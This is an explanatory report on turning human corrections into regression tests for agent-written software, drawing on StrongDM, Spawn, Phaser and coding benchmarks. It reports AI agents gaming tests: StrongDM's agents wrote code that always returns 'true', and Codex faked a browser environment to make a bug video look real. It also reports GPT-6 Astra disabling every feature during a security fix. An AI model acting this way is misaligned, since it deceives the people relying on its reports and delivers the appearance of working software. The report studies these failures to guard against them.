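# Regression test libraries built from human corrections in agent-written software

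## What is a regression test library built from human corrections?

A regression test library built from human corrections is a collection of automated tests, each written after a person pointed out a fault in the software. Suppose an AI agent has written a platform game, and a player reports that the hero falls through the moving bridge on level two whenever the bridge changes direction. An agent writes a test that puts the hero on the bridge, runs the game until the bridge turns round, and checks that the hero is still standing on it. The test fails at first and passes once the agent has repaired the game. The test then runs on every later version of the game. If someone later reworks the physics and the hero falls through the bridge again, the test fails and the new version does not ship.

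Some teams now use coding agents to write and change a program. Other agents, called exercising agents, play or use the program to find faults. From time to time, a person looks at the result and says what is wrong and what should happen instead. Each of these human corrections becomes a test in a correction library ("the library"), and every new version has to pass all the tests in it.

Games are the clearest example, because many of their faults show only on the screen. Play2Code, a system that pairs a code-writing agent with a playtesting agent, starts from the observation that a game's source code can compile even though a button does nothing or the winning condition never triggers. A person playing the game notices such faults within seconds. A payroll program that rounds the wrong way has the same sort of problem, though users may take a month to report it.

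Stanford's *Automating Design Feedback for Interactive 3D Worlds* (2026), a course lecture, describes an experiment close to this arrangement. A language model used the rule book to write a version of the board game Catan and a growing set of tests, and simple agents played the game to find crashes and broken rules. Human corrections of bad moves went into a database that helped the agents play better. These corrections helped the testing only indirectly, since better players reach parts of the game that poor ones never see.

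### Agents, loops and oracles

*Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) defines a language model agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A coding agent uses a programmer's tools to read and edit files and run commands. It reads the error messages and tries again until it stops and reports that the work is done.

An agent loop is a second loop around that one. It is an ordinary program that gives a coding agent a task, checks the result and starts the next round without a person prompting each step. *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) explains the difference: when the model would have stopped by itself, the outer program decides whether to continue. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a typical round, in which the agent takes the next unfinished task from a list, writes the code and runs the tests. If they pass, it saves the change to the project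 and logs what it learned. The loop then wipes the agent's context (the text available to the model during one session) and begins again with the next task.

An automated test is a small program that runs part of the software under fixed conditions and compares the result with the expected one. Nobody has to watch, so developers can run many tests. SQLite is a database engine found in most phones and browsers, and its developers typically run about 304,700 test cases in a few minutes before adding each change to the code.

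A regression is behaviour that worked until a later change broke it. The textbook chapter *Test Selection, Minimization, and Prioritization for Regression Testing* traces the word to "regress", which means to return to a previous and usually worse state. If the bridge had never worked when the player first reported the falling hero, the fault becomes a regression only if it comes back after the repair.

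A test is harder to write than it looks because the tester has to know what ought to happen. Running the game with the hero on the bridge shows where the hero ends up, but the tester also needs a way to tell whether that is the right place. Testers call this an oracle.

Some oracles are easy to obtain. A crash is wrong in nearly any program. Sometimes another program can supply the answers. SQLite's developers run 7.2 million queries on their own engine and several rival databases and check that the results agree. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, used GCC, an established compiler, similarly. When the new compiler produced a broken Linux kernel, Carlini had GCC compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler only the rest. If the kernel then worked, the files compiled by the new compiler were not the source of the fault.

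A new game has no such twin, and there is no written rule for whether a jump feels too heavy, so the person is the oracle. A human correction stores a judgement the person made once as an expected result that a machine can check from then on. The judgement covers one situation, though, and the person usually did not say how far it extends beyond that.

Testers can measure how well their tests catch faults by deliberately adding faults to a program and calculating the share that the tests detect, called the mutation score. SQLite's developers use a script to alter the branch instructions in the compiled program one at a time, and check that the tests catch each change.

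A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, often because the outcome depends on timing or random numbers, both of which are common in games. Fuzzing tests software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs, usually to see whether any of them cause a crash. One of SQLite's fuzzers checks about 500 million cases a day. A property test checks a rule that must hold for many inputs, such as "the hero never ends up inside a wall, whatever the player presses", whereas the bridge test replays one recorded example. tgvashworth's *How I rebuilt a game from my childhood using Claude* describes an agent-written game with 647 tests, some of them property tests.

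### The habit of testing every fixed bug

Programmers were turning bug reports into tests long before agents wrote code. Extreme Programming, a software development method from the late 1990s, made this a rule. Its *When a Bug is Found* requires a test to guard against the return of any bug found in a released product, and says the test should be written before debugging starts. Writing the test first helps the customer say concisely what is wrong and gives the programmers a failing test to fix, so they know when they have finished. The agent in the bridge example followed the same order when it confirmed that the new test failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one. This report calls that procedure the fail-then-pass check.

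O'Reilly's *Starting Feedback*, a chapter from a pocket guide to the method, gives a practical reason for writing these tests, which is that programmers too often fix a bug and then reintroduce it, several times over. The chapter adds that these tests accumulate around the worst code, where a project needs them. SQLite's developers apply the rule strictly and do not count a reported bug as fixed until the test suite has new cases that would expose it. This has added thousands of tests over the years.

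*Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* (Yoo and Harman, 2010) surveys academic research on managing tests that have already accumulated. The simplest policy, which Yoo and Harman call retest-all, is to run every existing test on every new version. As software evolves, its test suite grows until retest-all becomes impractical. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove redundant tests, select those that a change could affect, or run tests in an order that reveals failures early.

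Yoo and Harman distinguish corrective from progressive regression testing, a distinction they take from Leung and White. It matters more for human corrections than it did for the research they surveyed. In corrective regression testing, the specification (what the software should do) stays the same and only the code changes, so the old tests remain valid. In progressive regression testing, the specification changes, and some old tests become obsolete because they check for behaviour that nobody wants any more.

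A human correction can leave the specification alone or change it. "The hero falls through the bridge" reports a bug under the existing specification. "The hero should jump higher" changes the specification and may make many previously correct tests wrong. Yoo and Harman note that the literature on reusing tests deals largely with the first, corrective kind. It therefore offers the least help when people change their minds, which they often do while playing a half-finished game.

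### Ralph

Geoffrey Huntley popularized the agent loop, which he named Ralph after Ralph Wiggum from *The Simpsons*. In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex (2026) describes seeing Huntley present it to about fifteen people in June 2025. Huntley published it in a blog post that July, and by December Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had released an official plugin of the same name.

*Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* describes Ralph, which in its purest form is a single line of shell script that feeds the same prompt file to a coding agent in an endless loop. Huntley, who wrote the post, used it to build a programming language called CURSED. The agent does one task per loop because results get worse as the context fills up. Tests are one form of what Huntley calls backpressure, which is anything that automatically rejects bad code. Huntley warns that the operator will still sometimes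 wake up to a project that no longer compiles.

This scheme included human corrections from the start, but the operator added them to the prompt. Huntley compares this to putting up signs in a playground. When Ralph falls off the slide, the operator puts a sign beside it telling him not to jump. The signs accumulate, and "eventually all Ralph thinks about is the signs", so the operator has to start over.

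A correction library stores each human correction as a test instead of an instruction in the prompt. An instruction takes up room in the context every round and works only if the model follows it. Huntley told the agent in capital letters not to write placeholder code and threatened to yell at it, but in the early days this did not always work. A test can stay out of the context until it fails, and the outer loop can then reject the change regardless of how the agent responds. However, the test uses machine time on every run.

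The agent can also change or delete tests. Huntley asks the agent to write down why each test exists, since later sessions will lack that reasoning when they decide whether to keep, change or delete it. The agent can delete the wrong test, or engage in test gaming, which means making the tests pass without delivering the behaviour they were meant to check.

### Why agents sharpen an old problem

Human programmers break old features as well. They do it more slowly, and they usually have some memory of what they built.

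At the software company Honeycomb, the number of changes merged into the main codebase on a peak weekday rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026, according to Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*. The codebase doubled in sixteen and a half months, while the previous doubling took nearly three years, and AI contributed to at least 82.6% of the new lines in June 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the company's merged code at more than 80% in May 2026. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

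Nobody reads eight times as much code with the same care as before. In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher describes human review as the stage where work now backs up. Automated tests are one of the few checks that teams can scale by adding machines.

The other difficulty is that agents don't remember earlier sessions. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* borrows Anthropic's comparison to a project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive each time with no memory of what came before. A person who fixed the bridge last month would recognise the odd line in the physics code that keeps the hero on it. A fresh session has only the project's files, and may well remove that line if no comment or test explains it. Carlini's compiler project had a similar problem. Each agent began in a fresh container with no context, and near the end of the project new features frequently broke existing ones. Carlini added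 stricter automatic testing of every change, which helped but did not stop the breakage altogether.

### Two claims

People who recommend a correction library tend to promise both that the faults it lists will not come back and that the software as a whole is reliable. A passing library is much stronger evidence for the first promise than for the second.

The claim that listed faults will not return covers a finite set of situations, and running the tests checks it almost directly. A fault can still return even though its test passes. The test may be narrower than the complaint. For example, it may check that a game's hero stays on the bridge in level two, while the hero still falls through the bridge in level five. An agent may also have weakened the test, or the test may be flaky and pass by luck. A team can inspect a given test for each of these defects.

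Reliability concerns everything the software might do, but the library holds only faults that somebody has already seen. If a game reads six buttons sixty times a second, one second of play allows 2^360 sequences of input, roughly a 1 followed by 108 zeros, and a few hundred tests sample almost none of them. The problem is smaller than this count implies, because most of those sequences lead to much the same result and players report faults in the parts of the game that people actually visit.

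SQLite shows how much the two promises can differ. Its developers had not only followed their rule about bugs but also spent years on tests that exercise every branch of the core code in both directions. After a practical new fuzzer appeared in 2014, fuzzing for a while found many problems that these tests had missed. Carlini warns that when tests pass, people are tempted to think an autonomous system has finished its work, which is rarely true. To back the promise of reliability, a team needs evidence from outside the library, such as the rate at which players still report faults that no test covered.

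## How do teams run the loop today?

Several teams have published accounts of how they run an agent loop. The loops differ mainly in how much a person can stop, but most of them go through similar steps.

### One full cycle

A round starts with a queue of tasks, usually in an issue tracker, a shared list of bugs and feature requests. Both people and programs add tasks to it. In the online game Spawn, players change the world by typing requests to an AI character called Savi. About 60% of the work on Spawn starts from an error in the live game, a bug report from Savi, something odd in the logs or a feature request, according to the company's Jacob Sansbury (quoted in Willison, 2026). Whoever sets the priorities can hold a task back.

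Suppose the next task is to add an ice level to the platform game with the moving bridge. A coding agent receives the task and a copy of the project, usually in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't damage anything else. The agent changes the physics so that the hero can slide. It then submits a pull request, a proposed change that is not yet part of the main codebase.

The outer program runs the library and any other tests on the proposed change. If a test fails, the program automatically sends the error message back to the coding agent and holds the change. Kenny (2026), in *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver*, calls these tests the floor because they protect behaviour that already works. Before running them, Kenny's loop restores the data, services and code to a known state. It records no score if the environment is unhealthy, because missing data can look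 like a fault in the program and lead the agent to change code that worked.

Next, agents exercise the software and pass on reports of what went wrong. Kenny's loop takes a request that a person wrote or approved and sends it through the same screen or interface that a user has. It then checks both what changed and what appeared on the screen, since software can describe the right action without performing it.

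A recording makes a fault report more useful, but it can also mislead. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find the change that had introduced a bug in mid-2025. Codex produced a convincing video of the feature working before a certain change and failing after it. Luu repeated the steps by hand and discovered that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result. Luu has since found that having independent agents recheck each alleged fault substantially reduces false alarms.

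A person then reviews the agent's work. Some teams require this review before a change can go further. *The Agent That Never Merges* (Hutchison, 2026) describes a pipeline at the company Vycari that sorts issues, plans the work and builds changes overnight, but leaves the merging to people. Other teams release changes first and review them afterwards.

A person who sees the hero fall through the bridge again may write only a one-sentence correction, and somebody has to decide what kind of complaint it is. At Spawn, an agent classifies each report as a real bug, something the team won't fix, or intended design that needs a decision.

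An agent can now write the new test, and this step most needs limits on what the agent may change. Kenny lets the agent edit ordinary code freely. For files that cross a boundary set by the team, the agent may only propose a change, and a person decides. The agent cannot alter the approved requests, the existing checks or the scoring rules. It may add a check for a fault it has observed, but it may not change a part of the product and the measure of that part in the same round.

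Huntley, who used to put corrections into Ralph's prompt, now turns some of them into checks as well. In a passage Willison quotes, Huntley gives the example of an agent that ignores the project's own diagnostics module. Instead of adding another instruction to the prompt, Huntley writes a script that rejects any change bypassing the module and returns an instruction to use it.

In Kenny's loop, the agent repairs the fault and then adds the check. The loop then resends the original request, records the result and moves on to the next task. Extreme Programming puts the test before the repair. Because Kenny's check comes after the repair, the team has to run it on the faulty version to find out whether it would have caught the fault.

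### A person plays the game first

Phaser (2026), the firm behind a long-established framework for making browser games, sells a Game Agent that builds a game from a customer's description. The original framework suited people who read the manual over several weeks. For the agent, the firm wrote a new engine with far fewer commands and added ready-made components, such as a ship that flies freely or a boss that fights in phases.

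Agents do most of the work of building this stock. As Phaser describes it, an agent studies a brief and some screenshots of a known game and lists the parts it needs. Other agents build the missing parts, each inside a small playable test program. Automated checks then test the mechanics without a screen. Another agent assembles the whole game, and a person plays it.

In a game modelled on the arcade shooter Gradius, the person noticed within minutes that the landscape scrolled in ugly steps while the figures moved smoothly. Checks that could prove a power meter worked correctly had missed this. Phaser added the problem to the component's list of known pitfalls. The reusable parts then went into a shared database. Five of the Gradius game's nine major systems came from the existing stock of parts, and building the game led to three improvements in the components.

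This applies a correction more widely than a test in a single game would, because every later game that uses the component starts from the corrected code. But a list of pitfalls works like Huntley's signs in the playground, and Phaser mentions no automated check that would fail if the uneven scrolling came back.

Customers' games follow a shorter process. The agent builds the game in a sandbox, runs its acceptance tests (which check the finished game as a whole) and publishes it when they pass, so the customer may well be the first person to play it. The sandbox can read the shared components but can't change them. Lessons from one customer's game can reach other games only through a separate publishing step that a person controls. Phaser gives no figures for faults in the components or the finished games.

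At other companies, people make corrections before release by reading code. *Prompt to Prod* (Swerdlow, 2026) describes how Roblox, the online game platform, draws lessons from past code reviews and gives them to its agents as examples. At OpenAI, agents wrote all the code for the product that places ads in ChatGPT. The team combined several layers of testing with batch reviews of pull requests, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026). OpenAI's Brian Yang still listed poor-quality code and unsafe actions by agents among the ways the process failed.

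### StrongDM writes its expectations down beforehand

StrongDM, which sells access-management software, removed people from writing and reviewing code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) calls this arrangement a software factory. The three-person team started in July 2025 with a rule against writing code by hand. Agents write code from specifications and scenarios, run it against the scenarios, and keep working until the results are good enough. McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, suggests that a team still has room to improve if it spends less than $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

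StrongDM's team began with ordinary tests, but the agents soon gamed them, for instance by writing code that always returns "true". The team therefore moved to scenarios, which are user stories that run from start to finish, such as a new employee asking for access to a shared folder. The team often keeps these scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't rewrite them, much as machine learning researchers hold back data to test a model after training. The section on trusting agents with tests discusses how far hidden tests prevent cheating.

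A language model judges the results, because much of StrongDM's software contains agents and may do the same job acceptably in several ways. The team replaced pass or fail with a measure it calls satisfaction, which is the fraction of all observed runs through all the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

Under this fraction, a new version can undo an old correction and still score higher. Suppose agents run 1,000 scenarios once each, and the judging model finds 950 results satisfactory. The next version breaks a scenario that a customer had complained about and repairs two others. Satisfaction rises from 95% to 95.1%, although the customer's fault is back. A correction library would have rejected the new version. StrongDM could catch the fault by tracking that scenario separately, but the overall fraction doesn't reveal it.

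StrongDM's software works with services such as Okta, Jira, Slack and Google Drive, which limit how many requests a program may send. To run scenarios in large numbers, the team had agents build clones that imitate the services' outward behaviour. Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the agents worked from each service's public documentation and the popular software packages programmers use to connect to it. They aimed for full compatibility with those packages. The team can now run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on a live service.

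Willison visited the StrongDM team in October 2025 and saw a clone of Slack in which simulated employees introduced themselves and waited for access to other systems. The clones also make failures easier to repeat because, according to StrongDM's *Techniques*, the team can replay test conditions exactly. StrongDM treats the code as opaque and judges it only by its external behavior.

People still decide what the software is for and express this in specifications and scenarios, so a human correction would probably take the form of a new scenario or a more precise version of an old one. That works better for expectations somebody can state before the agents start than for a fault like the uneven scrolling at Phaser, which nobody thought to mention until they saw it. McCarthy gives no defect figures either, and the account comes from a company with a commercial interest in the method.

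### Users report what they find

Luu built a pipeline that starts later, when a customer sends a support ticket by chat or email. Agents turn the ticket into a pull request, and a person at the company reviews every fix. Luu knows of no false positives so far. That result is hard to judge without knowing how many tickets the pipeline has handled, but Luu at least reports an outcome and isn't selling a ticket pipeline.

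The pipeline also tries to extend the tests, and this step most resembles a correction library. The aim is coverage that would have found the reported bug, would catch it if it came back, and might expose others. Luu says this works "ok-ish", finding real bugs and improving coverage but leaving plenty of room for improvement.

Luu thinks more in terms of generating new tests than of recording one example for each complaint. At the chip designer Centaur, where Luu spent ten years, the team kept almost every test that had led to a bug fix. But it used only about a fifth of its machines to run these old tests, and used the rest to generate and run new ones. For the platform game, this approach might produce a test generator that puts the hero on many kinds of moving platform, which could catch the fault on level five as well as level two.

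At Spawn, when a player or Savi runs into a fault, Savi files a report. An agent usually delivers a change to the player within an hour and tells them in the same chat. The company releases new versions hourly, treats an hour without a release as an incident of the highest severity, and can reverse a broken change in 30 seconds. This costs more than $3 million a month in tokens. The figures Willison quotes cover speed and spending, but not how often faults return.

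A failure at Spawn shows what narrow checks can miss. The team asked the model GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review, and everything stopped working because Astra had disabled every feature, marking each to be switched back on after the security work. That version could have passed tests that covered only the security holes, but it would have immediately failed tests that opened the game and tried to build a castle.

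Veerman's *An AI Builds a Doom Clone While You Sleep* describes a much smaller project, Daily Doom, a browser shooter that an agent extends every night. People file ideas and bug reports as tickets during the day, and the agent works on these first. When fewer than three tickets remain, it comes up with improvements and files them itself. On the second day, the game had 6,050 lines of code and 27 passing tests. Using the model on the first day had cost 81 cents.

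A playtester bot starts each new version in a browser, plays through set scenarios and compares screenshots with stored ones. It checks that the player can move without passing through walls, that weapons fire and that enemies take damage. It also tracks the frame rate, because the agent once made the game extremely slow. A person sees the result in the morning, and any complaint goes into the queue for the next night.

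Veerman describes no rule that every bug fix must include a test, so a complaint can be lost when the agent closes the ticket. The stored screenshots only partly make up for this, because they record how the game looked earlier, whether or not anyone was happy with it. If demons had walked through a certain wall from the start, a new screenshot of a demon halfway through it would match the stored one. Veerman gives no figures for bugs that returned after being fixed.

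### Merging first and repairing afterwards

Steve Yegge, a programmer and essayist, no longer requires human review before merging agent-written code. *The Shape of Things to Come* (Yegge, 2026) describes work on Wyvern, an online game Yegge began in 1996 that still has paying players, using agents coordinated by a private system called Wheelhouse. Yegge predicts that by next year human code review will be only a formality for compliance audits. LinearB, a company that makes tools for engineering teams, says in its podcast that Yegge already looks at neither the code nor the pull requests.

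Yegge arrived at this arrangement because tests took too long. Danjou's *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing* gives the figures from the essay. About forty agents produce roughly 175 changes a day, and sometimes 250. Building and checking one version takes about half an hour, so one build machine can handle at most 48 versions a day. Yegge first grouped changes in batches of ten. When a batch failed, the system split it repeatedly to find the change that caused the failure, which took several more builds. The queue grew to 166 changes.

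Yegge now lets about a hundred changes pile up and merges 120 to 150 at once. When the combined version fails, a group of agents looks for the causes and fixes them. A correction library could still run under this scheme, but it would report faults instead of blocking them. If the hero fell through the bridge again, the test would report it only after the fault had entered the main codebase along with more than a hundred other changes.

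Danjou objects that this makes repairs harder. The agents that wrote the changes have finished by the time the test fails, so the repairing agents have to work out what each change was meant to do. Danjou would keep the check before merging and send each failure back to the agent responsible. Danjou sells software that queues changes for merging, which is a reason for caution, but admits that no such product sends failures back this way yet. Danjou also concedes that a failing main codebase causes Yegge little trouble, because nobody else works on it. The failure would be an outage for a second team that depended on the same code.

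Wyvern also still needs people for creative work. Yegge writes that current models cannot produce its artwork, maps, lore or storylines, and that players immediately reject what the models make. Such human judgements are hard to turn into tests.

LinearB describes how Yegge tries to pass some of this experience on to his agents. Each agent has a named role that persists across sessions and model changes. Agents used to finish their work without learning what became of it, so Yegge now has the system report back to them on what they shipped. This may improve an agent's intuition, but the lesson stays in its memory, where it can't block a bad change. Yegge is also paid to teach these techniques to companies.

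### Where the correction enters

| Account | Where a person's correction enters | Where the lesson stays | Figures given | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phaser | A person plays the assembled game before its parts enter the shared stock | Corrected components and lists of pitfalls | Components reused | Sells the Game Agent |
| McCarthy (StrongDM) | Specifications and scenarios | Scenarios, often outside the codebase | Scenarios per hour, spending | Software company describing its own method |
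| Luu | A customer's support ticket, then review of the fix | Repaired code and added test coverage | No known false positives | None in the pipeline |
| Veerman (Daily Doom) | A ticket filed after a nightly version | Repaired code | Lines of code, tests, cost | None apparent |
| Yegge (Wyvern) | Reactions of Yegge and the players | The agents' lasting roles | Agents and changes per day | Paying players and paid teaching |

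When a person corrects a fault early, users never encounter it, but the person can only ask for what they foresee. Someone who plays the finished game can react to things that nobody put in the specification. Customers cover far more situations than one tester, but they have to experience the faults to find them.

Luu's pipeline is the only one of the five designed to turn each complaint into lasting test coverage, and a person still reviews every fix. Luu has also tried having groups of agents improve the loop among themselves, which helped. But Luu has not found a way to make such a loop work well without outside feedback, either from a person checking occasionally or from releasing the software to some users and watching the results.

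## How does a human correction become a lasting test?

In a shooting game, a player fires a laser that passes through every enemy in its path, then switches back to the ordinary gun and notices that its bullets now pass through enemies too. Phaser lists this fault among the known pitfalls of its shooting components. Creating and destroying hundreds of objects a second is slow, so programmers reuse objects from a fixed pool, a technique that Game Programming Patterns' *Object Pool* describes. A laser that leaves the screen returns to the pool, and the next shot reuses it. If the launch code turns the "piercing" field on for lasers but never turns it off for other shots, the next ordinary bullet also pierces enemies.

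The repair takes one line of code. Keeping the fault away takes seven steps.

1. Record the complaint and the state of the game: the version, the level, the weapons fired and the random seed (the number that determines the game's chance events). Without these, an agent will probably fire one ordinary bullet in a new game, watch it stop at the first enemy and close the ticket.
2. Reproduce the fault on demand. An agent that skips this step may repair something else.
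3. State what should happen instead. Otherwise the agent decides, and the test enforces its decision from then on.
4. Write a test that sets up the situation and checks for the stated result. Without a test, the repair lasts only until a later change undoes it.
5. Run the fail-then-pass check. Without it, nobody knows whether the test can detect the fault.
6. Store the test with its origin: the player's words, the date and the version. A later session that lacks these can't tell whether a failing test is out of date.
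7. Require the test for every merge. If the test is optional, a version that fails it can still ship.

### Reproducing the fault

In *Tracking feedback with Claude Code*, Franklin describes a low-effort way to record corrections. Franklin plays OnTrack, a railway game still in development, for an hour without fixing anything and reports each annoyance to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An hour easily produces more than 50 reports. The agent checks for duplicates, adds notes from the code and stores each item in a database. One entry records that a progress bar vanishes when a train runs late, and that letting any train fall more than two stops behind will reproduce the fault. An agent could write a test from that entry, but the post describes no such test. An item marked as done drops off the default list, and without a test, somebody would have to notice if the progress bar vanished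 again.

Even a careful report can leave out a condition the fault depends on. Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SWT-Bench*, give an example from Day.js, a date library. A user supplied a date and the text the library should have produced for it. The text depended on how far the date was from the present, so a test had to set the clock to reproduce the fault. It also had to switch on the right plugin.

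The bullet fault also depends on a hidden condition: the game must reuse a bullet that was previously a laser. A game with 200 bullets in its pool may pick one that has never been a laser, so the test needs a pool of one.

### Stating the right result

The correction "Bullets go through enemies" doesn't specify whether an ordinary bullet should stop at the first enemy or carry on with less force. The player can settle this in one line by saying that an ordinary bullet stops at the first enemy it hits.

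Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, found some evidence that adding a sentence of guidance to a bug report helps tools turn it into a working test. They sorted 435 failed attempts by two tools, and in 58 of them the test checked for the wrong thing. They then added guidance to eleven of the reports and tried again. Seven of the new tests worked, including all three that had previously checked for the wrong thing. Guidance helped least when the model didn't understand the library it was testing, fixing only two of those six cases.

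The experiment covered only eleven cases and one small model, GPT-5-mini, and the researchers already knew what had gone wrong when they wrote each sentence. The results suggest that a precise statement is valuable, but players may not supply one unless asked.

With the right result settled, an agent can write a test that replays the reported case:

```
test "an ordinary bullet stops at the first enemy":
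    game = new_game(pool_size = 1)
    laser = game.fire("laser")
    game.remove(laser)             # back to the pool
    near, far = game.place_two_enemies_in_line()
    game.fire("ordinary")          # reuses the same object
    game.run(seconds = 2)
    check near.hits == 1
    check far.hits == 0
```

Without the check on the near enemy, the test would also pass if the gun never fired.

### The fail-then-pass check

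Kusama and colleagues write the fail-then-pass check as two conditions, exec(t, R) = F and exec(t, R ∘ X) = P. Here t is the test, R is the faulty code, R ∘ X is the same code after the repair X, and F and P mean fail and pass.

If the agent had left the pool at 200 bullets, the ordinary bullet would have been a fresh object, and the test would have passed on the faulty version. If the fault later came back, the test would still pass and nobody would know, because a useless test and a good one both pass while the game works. Skipping the check can also produce something worse, a fault-enforcing test, which the section on trusting agents with tests discusses.

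The test also has to fail because of the bug. If it fails because an image file is missing, the repairing agent might happen to restore the file, and the test would then pass with the bug still there. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* therefore recommends having the agent reproduce the bug as a test and confirming that the test fails for the expected reason. The team saves the test to the project before the repair starts and blocks the agent from editing it.

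To check a test before anyone has repaired the fault, *Echo* (Fei, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has an agent write a provisional repair and runs the test against that. AssertFlip, a tool covered in the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), first writes a test that passes on the faulty version, such as "the far enemy takes a hit", and then reverses the check. This confirms that the setup runs before the tool relies on a failure. When Filippelli and colleagues ran AssertFlip with GPT-5-mini, 17% of its tests failed to reproduce the bug properly, against 39% for OpenHands, a general-purpose agent. But AssertFlip produced only 263 tests to OpenHands' 464, so OpenHands still had more tests that reproduced the bug properly.

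The fail-then-pass check can't detect a misunderstanding that the test and the repair share. If an agent wrongly believes that ordinary bullets should pierce small enemies, it can write a repair that makes them do so and a test that accepts it. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often repairs accepted by an agent's own tests were correct. With a fairly small open model, the rate was 26.8%, and training the model to write tests that reject wrong repairs raised it to 41.7%. Both figures depend on how many wrong repairs the researchers ran the tests on. Even so, they are a good reason to take the expected result from the person who complained.

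### How often agents succeed

The broadest measurement comes from Kusama and colleagues, who gave agents 340 reports from open-source projects in eight programming languages and asked them to write tests without seeing the repair. Two earlier benchmarks of this kind, SWT-bench and TDD-Bench-Verified, cover only Python, according to *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026). They overstate how well agents do across languages, because agents do better in Python than in most others.

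Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 5 performed best. For 89% of the reports, it wrote at least one test that failed on the faulty version, and for 79%, at least one such test also passed after the repair. Only 65% counted as successes, because the benchmark also required every test the agent wrote to pass on the repaired code. The success rate was 82.5% in Python and 52.5% in C++.

A team that already has the repair can discard the tests that fail on it, so the 79% is closer to what the team would get in practice. The remaining fifth need another attempt or a person. The computing cost is low, at about $1.15 per report for this combination. A much cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded on 55% for less than two cents per report.

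Some of the failures are avoidable. In one case, an agent wrote a test that reproduced the fault, then edited it to satisfy the project's style rules, and the edited test no longer exercised the fault. Repeating the fail-then-pass check after the last edit would have caught this. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *ReProAgent*, try to prevent mistakes earlier by splitting the work into the steps a developer would follow. Their agent locates the bug, works out its cause, plans the test and then writes it.

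Players' complaints are probably harder to turn into tests than the reports in these benchmarks. The reports in Multi-SWT-Bench average 178 words and concern software whose output is mostly text. A player's complaint may be only four words long, such as "Bullets go through enemies", and describe a fault that appears on a screen.

### Keeping the test and its history

Suppose a designer later adds a power-up that lets ordinary bullets pierce for ten seconds. If an agent switches it on by default, the bullet test fails, and the agent must decide whether the game or the test is wrong. The original complaint shows that the player objected to a property left over from the laser. The test can therefore stay as it is, with the power-up switched off.

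*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar discipline to a system that stores people's corrections to agents. The system ties each rule to the user's own words and drops a requirement only when the user explicitly takes it back. Later feedback can narrow or replace a rule, so contradictory rules don't accumulate.

A program outside the agent's session should enforce the merge requirement. Claude Code has hooks, scripts that run automatically at set points in the agent's work, and one kind can keep the agent from finishing until a check passes. But according to Anthropic's *Best practices*, Claude Code lets the agent finish anyway after the hook has blocked it eight times in a row. A session can therefore end with a failing test, so the merge check has to stop the change.

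### Why tests come out narrow

The bullet test replays exactly what the player saw. Suppose a bullet has five fields that the launch code must reset: piercing, homing, damage, speed and colour. If a later change removes the line that resets damage, an ordinary bullet fired after a laser will do a laser's damage. The test will still pass, because the near enemy takes one hit and the far enemy takes none.

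The resulting tests are usually narrow because a complaint describes one case and the procedure so far doesn't require the test to cover others. A narrow test can satisfy the fail-then-pass check as easily as a broad one. *Closing the loop*, a guide by the software company Software Mansion, warns that many models write "leaky assertions", which catch only the exact issue the model has just been working on.

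Tests written by people can also miss part of a correction. *Probe to Generate* (2026) examines a repair that had to change both the output of `escape()` and the way another function, `urlize()`, processed web addresses afterwards. The developers' tests checked only `escape()`, so a repair that fixed only that function passed them all.

A fix can pass a test that existed beforehand, and that the agent couldn't rewrite, and still be wrong, so *Give Claude a feedback loop* goes too far in calling such a test proof that the bug is gone. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an audit called PatchDiff, which examined 877 repairs that had passed the tests of a widely used benchmark. Running all the projects' available tests showed that 68 of them (8%) were wrong. Comparing each repair's behaviour with that of the developers' own repair raised suspicions about 260, most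 of which the wider tests had missed. The auditors examined 77 of the suspicious repairs by hand and judged 22 wrong and four right, but couldn't decide about the other 51. The share of wrong repairs is therefore uncertain, but well above zero.

### Widening a test

The easiest way to widen a test is to vary its inputs. For example, the bullet test can run once for every pair of weapons instead of only for a laser followed by an ordinary bullet. SQLite's developers run one collection of about 50,000 distinct test cases with different parameters, which turns them into 2.4 million.

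The next step is to test neighbouring cases. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes replaying an input known to crash a program from testing inputs adjacent to the bug, which developers often do when they fix a bug themselves. For the shooting game, the neighbouring cases include other reused objects, such as enemies and explosions. Limits are also worth testing, and SQLite's tests use values on both sides of each one.

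The widest version states a rule. For the bullets, the rule is that a reused bullet must match a new one in every field:

```
test "a reused bullet matches a new one":
    for each kind of bullet:
        fresh = new_game(pool_size = 1).fire(kind)

        game = new_game(pool_size = 1)
        old = game.fire("laser")
        for each field in old:
            old[field] = an unusual value
        game.remove(old)
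        reused = game.fire(kind)

        for each field in fresh:
            check reused[field] == fresh[field]
```

The unusual values matter because, if lasers and ordinary bullets had the same speed, the test would pass even when the code failed to reset the speed.

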